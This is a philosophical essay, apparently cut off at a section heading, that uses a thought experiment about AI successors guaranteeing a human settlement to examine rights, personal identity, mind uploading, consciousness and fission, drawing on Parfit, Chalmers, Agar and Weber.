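# Whether Human Enhancement and Uploading Dissolve the Line Between Humanity and Its AI Successors

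## The claim, its possible holders and the ways people might change

Human enhancement uses technology to raise abilities that are already healthy, whereas medical treatment repairs damage from disease or injury. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) adopts the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between moderate enhancement, which lifts a person to or near the best that humans can now do, and radical enhancement, which lifts a person far beyond it. Agar's examples of present human limits are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the long life of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived from 1875 to 1997. Blackford allows that people could argue over whether a drug-assisted 100 metres in 9.2 seconds is radical, but not over whether internal machinery that let someone run like a cheetah would be. A person changed that much might become a posthuman, which *Why I Want to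 be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines as a being with at least one general capacity (for healthy life, thought or emotion) that greatly exceeds anything a human can now reach without new technology. Uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer, would be an even more drastic change.

Humanity's AI successors would be artificial agents, more capable than humans, that take over much or all of humanity's leading role in the world. One hope is that humans would keep a place beside them, with a right to go on living and developing in their own way. But people who exercised that right might enhance or upload themselves until they closely resembled the AI agents. Blackford recounts that the British scientist J. D. Bernal foresaw part of this in 1929. Bernal expected humanity to split, with one section "developing a fully balanced humanity" and the other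 "groping unsteadily beyond it". The puzzle about AI successors differs from this split because it concerns humans who come to resemble something that was never human.

### An example: the guaranteed settlement

Suppose AI successors run most of the world and sign a guarantee with a settlement of fifty thousand people. They promise not to interfere with the settlement, to supply it with land and energy, and to let "humanity" live and develop there as it chooses for as long as it likes.

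For two generations little changes. Then parents begin to edit their children's genes, first to prevent inherited disease and later to improve memory and lengthen life. Surgeons fit some adults with devices that connect the brain to a computer. As brain tissue ages, surgeons replace it with artificial parts, and in time many residents have no original brain tissue left. Others choose to have their brains scanned and live on as software. Nobody forces anyone, and few people make a change much larger than one a neighbour has already made.

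Four hundred years after the AI successors signed a guarantee to humanity, an inspector comes to check that they have kept it. She finds no broken term, but she cannot tell the residents from the AI successors. Both groups think at the same speed, run on the same materials, pursue similar aims and make similar things, and only the records show which group each individual started in. She has to record whether the AI successors have honoured the guarantee, but its text does not define "humanity".

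### What a claim is

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) divided rights into four elements, one of which is the claim. According to *Rights* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim that her employer pay her wages, because the employer has a duty to her to pay them. Claims can also exist without a contract, as when a child has a claim against abuse and everyone else has a duty not to abuse the child.

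Hohfeld's scheme separates a claim from a privilege, which is only the absence of a duty. Someone with a privilege to paint a bedroom red has no duty not to paint it red. If the residents of the settlement had only a privilege to enhance themselves, they would do no wrong by enhancing, but the privilege alone would put no duty on the AI successors to let them, whereas a claim would. A holder can also commonly waive a claim, as a neighbour does by inviting you onto land that you would otherwise have to stay off. So it matters who holds the claim, since only the holder, or someone with authority to act for the holder, can release the AI successors from the duty.

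Claims also differ in what they require of others. A negative right entitles its holder to non-interference, and a positive right to some good or service. The settlement's guarantee contains both, since a community left undisturbed but without energy to run its machines would be free to develop but unable to. The legal scholars Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein point out that every right costs something to enforce, and a legal system that protects citizens from assault can cost more than a welfare programme. Likewise, the negative part of the guarantee, keeping hostile AI systems away from the settlement, might cost its guarantors more than supplying the energy.

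Nobody has established that humanity has a claim of this kind against AI successors, or that AI successors would be agents that can owe duties. Both are assumptions of the puzzle, which is about what would count as honouring the claim.

### Why development and not only survival

Several writers give reasons to think that a guarantee of bare survival would leave out something important. Such a guarantee would be simpler to write and easy for an inspector to check, but AI successors could meet it by keeping a human population alive, comfortable and unchanged.

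Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, contrasts preservation with development. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that human extinction would be bad because people are attached to a form of life and want it to continue. Knutzen observes that, on this account, each generation might as well hope for a culture that never changes, except that some people happen to hold progressive values. He thinks this leaves out the value of progress. He asks the reader to imagine humanity a million years from now, when no further significant cultural change is possible. People would still have friendships, art and worthwhile projects, so their individual lives could be full of meaning, but the future as a whole would have lost a kind of meaning that it has now. A settlement that could never change after it was signed would lack that kind of meaning from the start.

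His main illustration is science, which he compares to a relay race lasting many lifetimes, in which early runners share in the win although they never see the finish. The goal is the systematic comprehension of nature, and Knutzen concedes that finite minds like ours may not be able to reach it. That concession can turn the case for cultural development into a case for enhancement. Blackford cites Jonathan Glover, who suggested in 1984 that humans might one day reach the limits of their intellect, and that their descendants might be thankful if someone had decided in advance to raise those limits. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* argues more broadly that the thoughts and experiences open to humans are presumably a tiny part of what is possible, and that humans may be as badly placed to picture the rest as chimpanzees are to picture human philosophy. His 2008 paper adds that if people normally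 grew into posthumans, they would regard failing to do so as a misfortune, as they now do when a child fails to develop adult capacities.

These are arguments that development would be good, but they don't yet show that anyone owes it to anyone. Knutzen argues from meaning and says explicitly that humanity need not be a moral subject in its own right, which leaves open to whom a duty would be owed. His argument also doesn't support unlimited development. The value he has in mind attaches to projects with a goal, so a humanity that had finished all its important projects would have no further reason of this kind to carry on. Transhumanists, the advocates of enhancement, come closer to claiming an entitlement. Bostrom reports in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that they think individuals should have broad discretion over which technologies they apply to themselves. That entitlement belongs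 to individuals, though, and would mainly require others not to forbid the technology.

The stronger conclusion requires another premise, for instance that an interest as weighty as the interest in developing gives others a duty to protect it. Agar would object earlier in the argument, because he thinks that people who fully understood radical enhancement would prefer to stay much as they are. He could still accept the settlement's guarantee, since people can have a claim to a freedom they would do better not to use fully. But he would not think the last three centuries of the story had gone well.

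### Who might hold the claim

Bostrom, Toby Ord, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and other philosophers who write about extinction define "humanity" in different ways, and the inspector has at least four candidates for whom the AI successors owe their duty to.

Living persons are the most familiar holders of rights. If they hold this claim, "humanity" is shorthand for each human being, the founders first and later everyone who comes to live in the settlement. The inspector would have to consider the residents one at a time. A founder who died naturally at eighty had what the guarantee promised her for as long as she lived. For a founder who lived through all four centuries, the answer depends on whether the being the inspector meets is still that founder. The inspector may well reach different verdicts for different residents.

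The line of descent is the chain from parents to children, whatever the children are like. If it holds the claim, the inspector can report that the guarantee has succeeded, because every resident descends from the founders and no AI successor does, however alike the two now are. She might hesitate over residents who began as scans, since it is unclear whether a scan has ancestors in the way a child does.

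The result is the opposite for the biological species, *Homo sapiens*, which has no members left in the settlement. It ended by gradually changing into something else, as some species do in nature, a process biologists call phyletic extinction. The AI successors neither caused nor prevented this, so the inspector must also decide whether their duty was only to leave the species alone or to ensure that it lasted.

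The last possible holder of the claim is human capacities and culture, including reasoning, humour, science, music and what one generation teaches the next. If the residents kept these through every change, the claim is fulfilled. But the AI successors are now indistinguishable from the residents, so they have the same capacities and culture. The claim would therefore be equally fulfilled if the settlement had died out in its tenth year, provided that the AI successors had taken up its culture. A reader who finds that absurd probably did not think culture was the holder.

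Some theories of rights exclude some of these four possible holders. According to the *Rights* entry, will theorists think a right's function is to give its holder control over someone else's duty, which makes the holder, in the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's phrase, "a small scale sovereign". A person can exercise that control and waive the duty, but a species or a body of songs and theorems cannot decide anything. The rival interest theory, which ties rights to the holder's good, accommodates groups more easily, although it is still hard to say what is good for a species apart from what is good for its members. Knutzen's relay suggests a way round this. A runner can want her team to win without believing in a further entity, The Team, with its own moral standing. Claims of the species or the culture might likewise turn out to be claims of individual people, who are owed the continuation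 of something they care about.

Even if persons hold the claim, it is not always obvious which person can give it up. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse that consent even if he later asks for it, and in middle age he does. Parfit thinks she might reasonably regard her promise as owed to the young man she married, and her husband, a later self of that young man, as unable to release her from it. The settlement's founders are in something like the young man's position. If residents in the year 300 told the AI successors that the word "human" no longer mattered to them, one could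 fairly ask whether they could speak for the people who signed.

### The routes by which people might change

Four routes appear in the example, and they put different things at risk.

Genetic enhancement alters genes, usually at the start of a life, so that a child grows up with abilities its parents lacked. Plant breeders do something comparable when they select for larger grain. Genetic enhancement interrupts no one's mind, but the population drifts away from the species it started as.

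Devices connected to the brain add to an existing person, whose original brain keeps working, at least at first. A hearing implant that passes signals to a nerve is a modest example. A more advanced device would let someone recall the contents of a library as easily as a telephone number.

Gradual replacement swaps parts of the brain for artificial ones, a few at a time, while the person goes on living.

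Scanning records the structure of a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how it works. The result is a copy, and the original brain may or may not survive the scan. Nobody has yet moved a human mind by replacement or by scanning, and Blackford says of radical enhancement in general that our ability to contemplate it far surpasses our ability to bring it about.

### Being the same, being connected and being continuous

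The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* introduces numerical identity with the example of someone who points to a child in an old class photograph and says "That's me". Numerical identity is being one and the same thing at two times, which differs from exact similarity. Two new coins from one mint may be exactly alike, but they are still two coins. Numerical identity also differs from what people mean when they say that a friend has been a different person since her divorce. They mean that her character has changed, which presupposes that she still exists.

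Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at one time and at another. Parfit lists the links between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the later act that carries it out, and expressions of a lasting character trait. If you remember this morning's breakfast and post the letter you decided at breakfast to post, you have two such links to yourself at breakfast. Connectedness comes in degrees. Most people have many links to themselves a week ago and far fewer to themselves at age six.

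Psychological continuity is a chain of direct psychological links, such as memories. In Parfit's example, someone has entirely forgotten a day, but if on each day since then she remembered the day before, the chain connects her to it. The encyclopedia's example shows why philosophers needed continuity as well as direct links. A student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and in old age she remembers her law career but nothing of her youth. If direct memory were what made her one person, the old woman would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the student, but the old woman would not be the student, which is impossible. A chain removes the contradiction by connecting the old woman to the student through the lawyer. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) requires the links in the chain to be strong. For memory, this means that over each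 day there must be at least half the number of direct links that hold in most actual lives. He compares the overlapping links to the strands of a rope.

A founder in the settlement who changes slowly for four hundred years might pass Parfit's test every day, keeping at least half the usual number of psychological connections from one day to the next, and still end up sharing almost no memory, aim or trait with the woman who signed. She would be psychologically continuous with that woman but barely connected to her. Some philosophers would say that neither relation settles whether she still exists. On their view, human persons are organisms, and an organism persists through bodily processes. They point out that each of us seems to have once been a twelve-week foetus, although nothing psychological links an adult to a foetus that young. If they are right, a resident who now runs as software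 is not a founder, however good the chain of psychological connections.

### Three questions

The inspector's difficulty recurs in different forms whenever people who have been guaranteed freedom change a great deal. What she should write depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Is humanity's claim fulfilled or extinguished? The answer depends first on who holds the claim, and the four candidates disagree even when every fact about the settlement is known.

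2. How much psychological continuity does a "human" claim require? The requirement might be an unbroken chain, or some minimum of direct connectedness to people who lived before the change. It might also be nothing psychological at all, if the species or the line of descent holds the claim.

3. Could AI successors justly limit enhancement? If each person holds a claim to non-interference, an enforced upper limit on change looks like a breach of it. If the species holds the claim, and the duty is to see that the species lasts, the AI successors might fail in that duty unless they set a limit.

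## One person whose brain is replaced or scanned

Suppose one founder of the settlement decides at seventy to have her ageing brain replaced by a computer. Afterwards, something running on the computer answers to her name, remembers signing the guarantee and asks for the land and energy that the AI successors promised. If she survived the procedure, the AI successors still owe her whatever they owed her before, but if she died in it, they are dealing with a newcomer who resembles her.

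The standard discussion of such cases is *Mind Uploading* (2014), by the philosopher David Chalmers. It divides the question of survival into whether the upload would be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it, and whether it would be the person who was uploaded. An upload could be conscious without being that person, just as a perfect twin of Chalmers would have the same kind of conscious states without being him.

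### Three procedures and the state of the technology

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain and analyse it layer by layer, recording the neurons, any other relevant parts and the connections between them. They then load the records into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. Chalmers reports that many people expect this to be the first feasible form of uploading.

In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron in a living brain, learns to simulate that neuron's behaviour and takes its place once the simulation is good enough. The device may send the processing by radio to a computer outside the head. It then moves on to other neurons until no biological ones remain. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, calculate that devices working day and night would have to replace 10,000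 neurons every second to finish in 100 days, and a million every second to finish in one day.

Nondestructive uploading gathers the same information but leaves the brain working, so both the person and the upload exist afterwards. The devices just described might do this if they only observed the neurons. The alternative is a scanner that could record individual synapses from outside the skull, but Chalmers wrote that no such technology was on the horizon.

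In 2024 researchers published a connectome (a complete wiring map) of an adult fruit fly's brain, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published a reconstruction of a small piece of mouse brain. The destructive procedure needs a map of the brain's connections, but the model must also reproduce how each neuron behaves. In *The Singularity*, a reply to critics, Chalmers offered a timeline that he did not claim was science. He guessed that scientists would simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for the neurons' remaining internal structure and the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

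Neuroscientists also disagree about what a scan would have to capture. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports on a survey that Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston of Monash University led of 312 neuroscientists. Most agreed that memories have a physical basis that does not depend on the brain staying active, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to scan a preserved brain, but there was little agreement on what that basis is. Most of the philosophical debate assumes that the procedure works perfectly.

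### Whether the upload would be conscious

Biological theorists of consciousness think that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he sees no principled difference between the two.

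His main argument concerns a functional isomorph, an upload in which a computational element reproduces the inputs and outputs of each neuron and every other relevant part of the brain. Suppose surgeons gradually turn our founder's brain into one by replacing its parts. Each new part affects its neighbours exactly as the old part did, so she behaves as she always has and still says she is conscious. Her consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade over many replacements or stay throughout.

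If the patient's consciousness vanished when surgeons replaced a particular component, we could imagine replacing that component in ten smaller pieces and ask whether it would still vanish all at once. Repeating this leads either to a gradual fading or to a single neuron, or something smaller still, whose replacement switches off a whole mind. Chalmers finds the second extremely unlikely. If her consciousness faded, at some stage she would, for instance, see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. He thinks it implausible that a conscious being could be so badly mistaken about its own experience, so he concludes that she would most probably stay conscious.

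The argument depends on Chalmers's sense of what is plausible, which not everyone shares. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, takes the possibility of a fading mind seriously and compares it to Alzheimer's disease. Patients tend to notice the disease when they fail at things they used to manage. Someone whose brain parts had been replaced by unconscious substitutes would still manage them all, so she would have no sign that her mind was shrinking.

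In *Mind uploading* (2014), Massimo Pigliucci replies directly to Chalmers and attacks the theory that consciousness is a property of certain computations. He cites Jerry Fodor, a founder of the computational theory of mind, who came to think that it fits only specialised "modular" processes and not "global" ones such as consciousness. Pigliucci also argues that people read too much into the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a simple idealised computer can carry out any procedure that can be described as a mechanical rule. The thesis doesn't imply that such a machine can do whatever any physical system does, so it cannot prove that a computer could do what a brain does. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) presents his case at length, with criticisms.

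The IEET article dismisses the appeal to Fodor as an appeal to authority, and the point about Church–Turing because an optimist need not insist on a conventional digital computer. That seems too quick, since Chalmers himself says that a computational isomorph would be impossible if neurons worked in a way no computer could simulate, and he simply assumes that they don't.

Pigliucci has two further objections about the isomorph. The first is that a computer model of photosynthesis makes no food, so a model of a brain might not produce consciousness. Chalmers accepts that a simulated rainstorm is not wet. But a simulated computer is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is similar because it too depends only on organisation. The objection therefore doesn't settle the matter until we know which kind of property consciousness is. Pigliucci's second objection is that neurons have to grow, form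 synapses and respond to chemical signals, and only experiments can show whether silicon versions would work as well.

The IEET article agrees with him there. Engineers who copied everything in a brain would have built another biological brain, but if they left something out, it might be whatever makes the brain conscious. Outside measurements can show whether an artificial heart works, but no instrument detects consciousness. This is a good reason to doubt that any particular upload is conscious, but it doesn't show that conscious uploads are impossible, since not knowing how to build something now doesn't mean it can't be built.

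### Chalmers's arguments for pessimism and for optimism

Even if the upload is conscious, it might not be the founder. Chalmers gives two arguments about whether a person survives destructive uploading, and they reach opposite conclusions, so at least one of them must fail.

The pessimistic argument begins with nondestructive uploading. Yesterday technicians uploaded a man called Dave and left his brain and body alone. Two conscious beings now exist, whom Chalmers names BioDave and DigiDave, and most people would say that BioDave is Dave. The argument goes:

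1. When the procedure leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the procedure destroys the brain.
3. Therefore, when the procedure destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

Pigliucci endorses this reasoning and calls destructive uploading suicide, or murder.

An optimist could reject step 2 by adopting a closest-continuer theory, which says that a person survives as the later being most closely related to them. BioDave is the closest continuer while he exists, and DigiDave is if BioDave doesn't exist. The drawback is that Dave's survival as DigiDave would then depend on whether his original body is still alive in another room. Rejecting step 1 is harder. If DigiDave is Dave, BioDave has at least as good a case for being Dave, so the two would be a single person. This is hard to accept because they could have different experiences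 at the same time, with one enjoying his lunch while the other worries about his tax return.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best option is to treat nondestructive uploading as fission, the division of one person into two. Parfit held that in fission the original person is not identical to either of the two results, but stands to both in the relation that matters for survival. Dave would then survive as both BioDave and DigiDave, and the pessimist could not infer that Dave has died from the fact that DigiDave is not Dave. *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) examines the more general objection that if technicians could make many uploads of Dave, and Dave cannot literally become many people, then he does not survive even when they make only one.

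The optimistic argument begins with gradual uploading. Each month surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same work, until after 100 months no biological part is left. Chalmers argues in two stages, which join up like this:

1. Each month's replacement leaves the same person in existence as before.
2. Identity carries along the chain, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c.
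3. Therefore, the wholly artificial being after 100 months is Dave.
4. If Dave survives replacement over 100 months, he also survives replacement all at once.
5. Therefore, Dave survives instant uploading, although it destroys his brain.

Step 1 is hard to deny, because someone who denies it and considers smaller and smaller replacements will end up saying that the loss of a single neuron can kill a person. For step 4, Chalmers imagines speeding the process up from years to hours, then to minutes and seconds, and finds no point at which the speed makes a difference in principle. He also supposes that Dave is awake throughout. If no single replacement interrupts Dave's experience, one stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end, and Chalmers regards that as extremely strong evidence that the same person survives.

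A critic could say that steps 1 to 3 conceal a slow death, in which each month's Dave is mostly the Dave of the month before, but less and less the original. This critic would have to explain why the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains over the years does not slowly kill us too. Chalmers thinks a pessimist does better to reject step 4. If owners replace a ship's planks over many years, they still have the same ship, but a duplicate would be a new ship. Perhaps Dave's identity likewise passes through the partly replaced Daves, which instant uploading skips. Chalmers isn't sure how much the ship example shows, because whether something is the "same ship" seems partly a matter of words, while our own survival does not.

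He ends up leaning towards optimism but says he would hesitate before destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident about gradual uploading, and would accept it rather than live on in an increasingly slow biological body.

### Whether gradual replacement is any safer

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, two philosophers who replied to Chalmers in 2012, think this confidence is misplaced. They object to destructive uploading because the person would have to get from the brain to the computer without passing through the space between. In a passage that Wiley and Koene quote, they call this motion "oddly discontinuous". Chalmers answers that many things move like this. A university can move to another town the moment someone issues a decree, and a database can leave one machine and appear on another.

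Corabi and Schneider say that gradual uploading has the same defect, which occurs when the computer assembles its data and the upload comes into being. According to Chalmers, gradual uploading contains no such moment. A working system exists throughout, at first entirely biological, then 99% biological and 1% silicon, and so on. If it moves at all, it moves one neuron at a time. They disagree partly about what the procedure is. If technicians collected data slowly while the brain carried on, then switched on a finished emulation, Corabi and Schneider would be right that there was a jump. But that would be slow scanning, not the procedure Chalmers means.

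They also argue that if gradual uploading preserved the continuity of consciousness, technicians could produce that continuity in two places at once. Chalmers replies that a half-built upload has to work with the remaining brain. A spare copy that has no effect on the brain is not part of the person, and two copies that both drive the brain make up one system. Someone might still separate the two copies at the end, but that would be another case of fission, no more mysterious than slowly dividing a patient's brain while she is awake.

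Wiley and Koene attack the preference for gradual replacement from the other side. They do not argue in the paper that either method preserves the person, only that both methods do or neither does. Their link between the two is instant replacement, in which a device sits beside every neuron, learns what it does and takes over when someone flips a master switch. The argument has three steps:

1. Destructive scan-and-copy is equivalent to instant replacement.
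2. Instant replacement is equivalent to slow replacement.
3. Therefore, destructive scan-and-copy is equivalent to slow replacement.

For the first step, they suppose that the technicians use the scan to build an artificial brain that is atom for atom identical to the one replacement would have produced. The main remaining difference is how far the brain's functions move. Scanning moves them across the room or further, whereas replacement moves them only 10 to 100 microns, from each neuron to its device. Added up over all the neurons, though, the moves in replacement come to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. Anyone who thinks that distance matters must either name a distance beyond which the person dies or say that she survives a little less with every centimetre.

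Wiley and Koene argue for the second step in the same way, with speed in place of distance. If speed mattered, survival would either fail suddenly at some number of neurons replaced per second or diminish gradually as the replacement got faster. Since the artificial brains would be physically identical, no measurement could reveal the difference. They think it simpler to conclude that neither distance nor speed affects survival.

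One limit on their argument is that they compare replacement with a special kind of scan-and-copy. Someone who thinks a physical artificial brain could be a person, but a program on an ordinary computer could not, can accept all three steps and still refuse to become software.

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Clas Weber argues that a person can survive gradual replacement but not scanning. He points out that an identical end product does little to establish survival, because a perfect duplicate of your future self that had no causal connection with you would not be you. He accepts Wiley and Koene's first step for the sake of argument and rejects their second. He says the speed of replacement matters for ordinary things. A car that gets new parts over the years is the same car, but if mechanics discard every part in one day and assemble the same model from new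 ones, the result is a different car.

Weber then explains why the speed of replacement should matter. On his account, an object persists because its earlier states cause its own later states, as when a rock is red today because it was red yesterday. Philosophers call this relation immanent causation. If parts are replaced slowly, each new part has time to join the working object before the next old part leaves, so old parts always do most of the causing, whereas new parts do all of it if every part is replaced at once.

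He illustrates this with an object made of 100 equal parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. After ten units, 97 parts are old if one part changes per unit, 85 if five change, and 70 if ten change. If all 100 change together, none are old. The speed of replacement is therefore only a sign of how far the object is still producing itself.

Applied to the brain, this means gradual uploading involves one organ that slowly turns from neurons into silicon, whereas scanning and instant replacement involve two, one that ends and another that begins. Weber combines this with the "narrow" mental view of personal identity, which he calls arguably the standard view. It holds that a person survives only if the same mental hardware continues to support her mental life. On the "wide" view, any causal link between earlier and later mental states is enough, and a scan provides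 one. Someone who holds the wide view can therefore agree with everything Weber says about cars and still expect to survive scan-and-copy.

Weber presents selective optimism as reasonable but does not claim to have proved it. He accepts that somewhere between slow and instant replacement there must be a cut-off, or a range of cases in which it is indeterminate whether the person survived. Wiley and Koene thought this consequence intolerable. Weber thinks that most natural categories have such borderline cases, and that our own seems an exception only because we imagine our future from the inside, where a half-existing experience makes no sense.

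On his account, if the clinic had the devices share the work of the founder's neurons for several months, instead of only monitoring them, the devices would apparently count as old parts of her brain. She might then survive even if all her neurons stopped on the same afternoon.

In all these arguments the procedure succeeds perfectly, so the upload has the founder's memories, intentions and character, and the same amount of psychological continuity, whichever method the clinic uses. Weber and the defenders of the wide view disagree about what has to cause that continuity, so the AI successors could not identify which uploads are founders by requiring a "human" claimant to have a certain amount of it.

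### Choosing while philosophers disagree

The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked 931 professional philosophers about a related case, a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. As Chalmers reports, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives and 31% towards the view that she dies. Philosophers who favoured a psychological view of personal identity chose survival over death by 67% to 22%, while those who favoured a biological view chose death by 70% to 12%.

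Teletransportation is a less extreme test than uploading, because the traveller still arrives with a biological brain. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, describes the much larger follow-up, which covered 1,785 philosophers and 100 questions, including one about uploading. Respondents had to say whether "brain replaced by digital emulation" means survival or death, according to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*. Weber would need to know how quickly the replacement happens before giving either answer.

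Agar thinks this sort of disagreement is itself a reason not to upload. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expects that people will upload and become vastly more intelligent. Agar contrasts him with the philosopher John Searle, who denies that computers can think. Searle imagines himself in a closed room, following an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. His replies look to people outside like those of a native speaker, although he understands no Chinese. Searle thinks computers likewise manipulate symbols without understanding them.

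Agar calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. The possible outcomes are these:

| | Kurzweil is right: uploads are conscious | Searle is right: uploads are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to upload | You live, with enhancements that leave your brain intact | You live, with enhancements that leave your brain intact |
| Upload and destroy your brain | You live, with far greater enhancements | You are dead, and an unconscious machine replaces you |

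Agar says that someone who is 80% sure Kurzweil is right should still give Searle perhaps a 20% chance of being right, and that a 20% chance of death is enough to make uploading irrational. He counts gradual replacement as uploading once electronics become the main vehicle of a person's mind, so the wager also applies to the route Chalmers prefers.

If death counts as zero, a person who is 80% confident of surviving the upload does better on average by uploading whenever an uploaded life is worth more than 1.25 times a biological one. At 95% confidence, the figure is about 1.05. Agar therefore needs to show that the gain is small, and he offers two reasons. One is that extra benefits are worth less to people who already have a great deal. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are equal. Similarly,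 a long and healthy life with a moderately improved brain would already satisfy most of what people want. The other reason is that a radically enhanced mind might stop caring about its children or ideals, which would make uploading worse than staying biological even if it were perfectly safe. Bostrom, given his hopes for posthuman life, would presumably find a 25% gain easy to believe.

Neil Levy objects in *Searle's wager* (2011) that a rule against doing anything that might cause death gives no guidance, because too many ordinary actions might cause it. This is a good answer to Agar's claim that the wager requires only the possibility that computers cannot think. Elsewhere in the same paper, Agar takes a more defensible position, conceding that a tiny probability would not be enough and that the quality of Searle's argument matters.

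Agar makes an exception for people with little to lose, such as the terminally ill. He expects few candidates for uploading to be in that position, because he thinks medicine will learn to keep biological bodies alive long before anyone can upload a mind. Whether our founder should go to the clinic would therefore depend a good deal on what the settlement's doctors could do for her at seventy.

### What the upload would inherit

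If the founder survives, the upload has nothing to inherit. She is still the person the AI successors made their promise to, and they owe her what they did before. Chalmers and Weber would both say this of slow replacement, though not with equal confidence.

In nondestructive uploading, Chalmers thinks it is natural to say that BioDave, the biological original, keeps Dave's possessions and friends. DigiDave, the upload, presumably has some rights, but not to these, because he is not Dave. If this is instead fission, with Dave surviving as both, Chalmers admits that it is uncomfortable to explain why they should not have equal rights.

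Suppose, though, that the scan killed the founder. The upload is then not her, and being exactly like her does not give it her claim, just as an identical twin is not entitled to her dead sister's pension. The upload might still inherit some claims if the founder named it as her heir. If an employer owed her wages when she died, the employer now owes them to her estate. But the duty not to assault her did not pass to anyone, because it protected her in particular. Similarly, the upload could inherit the house and any energy already due to her, if the settlement's rules allow it. Her claim to go on living and developing as she chose seems more like the protection against assault, so it would have ended with her.

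The upload might instead have a claim of its own. If it is conscious, it has interests from its first moment, and it has joined the settlement much as a newborn child does. If the guarantee covers each later member of the community, the upload has the same kind of claim as other members, because it belongs to the community and not because it has the dead woman's memories. If the guarantee protects human culture, the upload also carries that culture. If it protects the species, the upload is not covered, and if it protects the line of descent, it is still unclear whether a scan has ancestors. Consciousness alone would be too broad a basis for membership, because a mind that the AI successors had built from nothing could also be conscious.

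An unconscious upload would have no interests that a claim to the house could protect, so the house should go to the next heir. But nobody could tell whether the upload was conscious. It would say that it was, and as Agar points out, it might be as sincere as a machine can be. If Wiley and Koene are right that no measurement bears on whether the upload is the founder, the inspector couldn't use brain measurements to settle that either.

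The AI successors would have to decide how to treat the upload without knowing whether it is the founder. If they honour its claim and it is not the founder, they have given some land and energy to a newcomer or, at worst, to a machine. If they refuse and it is the founder, they have broken their promise to a living person. That is a good reason to treat uploads as claimants, but not to encourage people to upload. If the pessimists are right and every founder chose to be scanned, all the founders would be dead and none of the uploads would complain.

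The AI successors also should not let an upload release them from their promises to the founder, at least while her body is alive to object, because an upload that is not her can waive only its own claims.

Before the procedure, the founder may choose for herself because she has a claim to non-interference. If she understands the disagreement, chooses the scan and dies, the AI successors have broken no promise to her, just as they would have broken none if she had died climbing a mountain. It would be different if they had assured her that she was certain to wake up, since nobody knows that.

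## One person copied into thousands

An upload is a program, so anyone with enough hardware can run it twice. Suppose the founder did survive her procedure, and the clinic then starts a second copy of her on another machine. Both copies remember signing the guarantee, and neither is closer than the other to the woman who signed it. This is fission again, also called branching, in which one person has two or more equally good continuers at the same time.

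### Why both copies cannot be the founder

If a is b and a is c, then b is c. Applied to the founder, this rule gives a short argument:

1. The founder is the first copy.
2. The founder is the second copy.
3. Therefore, the first copy is the second copy.

If the founder were the same person as each of two copies, the copies would be the same person as each other. That looks false, because someone could switch off one copy while the other kept running. So the founder can't be both. But the copies are exactly alike, so nothing could make the founder one of them and not the other, and it seems that the founder is neither.

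In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) denies that this would be anything like death. He considers an operation that the philosopher David Wiggins imagined, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have the man's character and seem to remember his life. People have survived losing half their brain, so the man could presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. He compares regarding the operation as death to regarding it as death to take a drug that doubles a person's years of life. The only difference is that after the operation the extra years run concurrently.

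Perhaps the man survives as one person with two bodies. Parfit doesn't think this is absurd. He imagines being able to disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of an exam, he divides his mind, tries two methods at once, then reunites it and writes out the better answer. Only one person sat that exam, but two men who lived at opposite ends of the earth, and might not recognise each other if they met, would have everything it takes to be separate people.

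This reasoning led Parfit to the view that Chalmers applied to Dave, that the original person is identical to neither result but keeps what matters in survival. Identity can only hold one to one, so it is not what matters. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* describe his alternative, "relation R", which is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. One person can stand in relation R to many people.

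Parfit (1993) replies to the philosopher Brueckner, who objected that Parfit must show, rather than assume, that relation R is what matters. The double-success argument supports the claim, but only for people who agree that the man would survive with one transplanted half of his brain. Someone who thinks a person is a living organism need not agree.

### Attempts to keep identity

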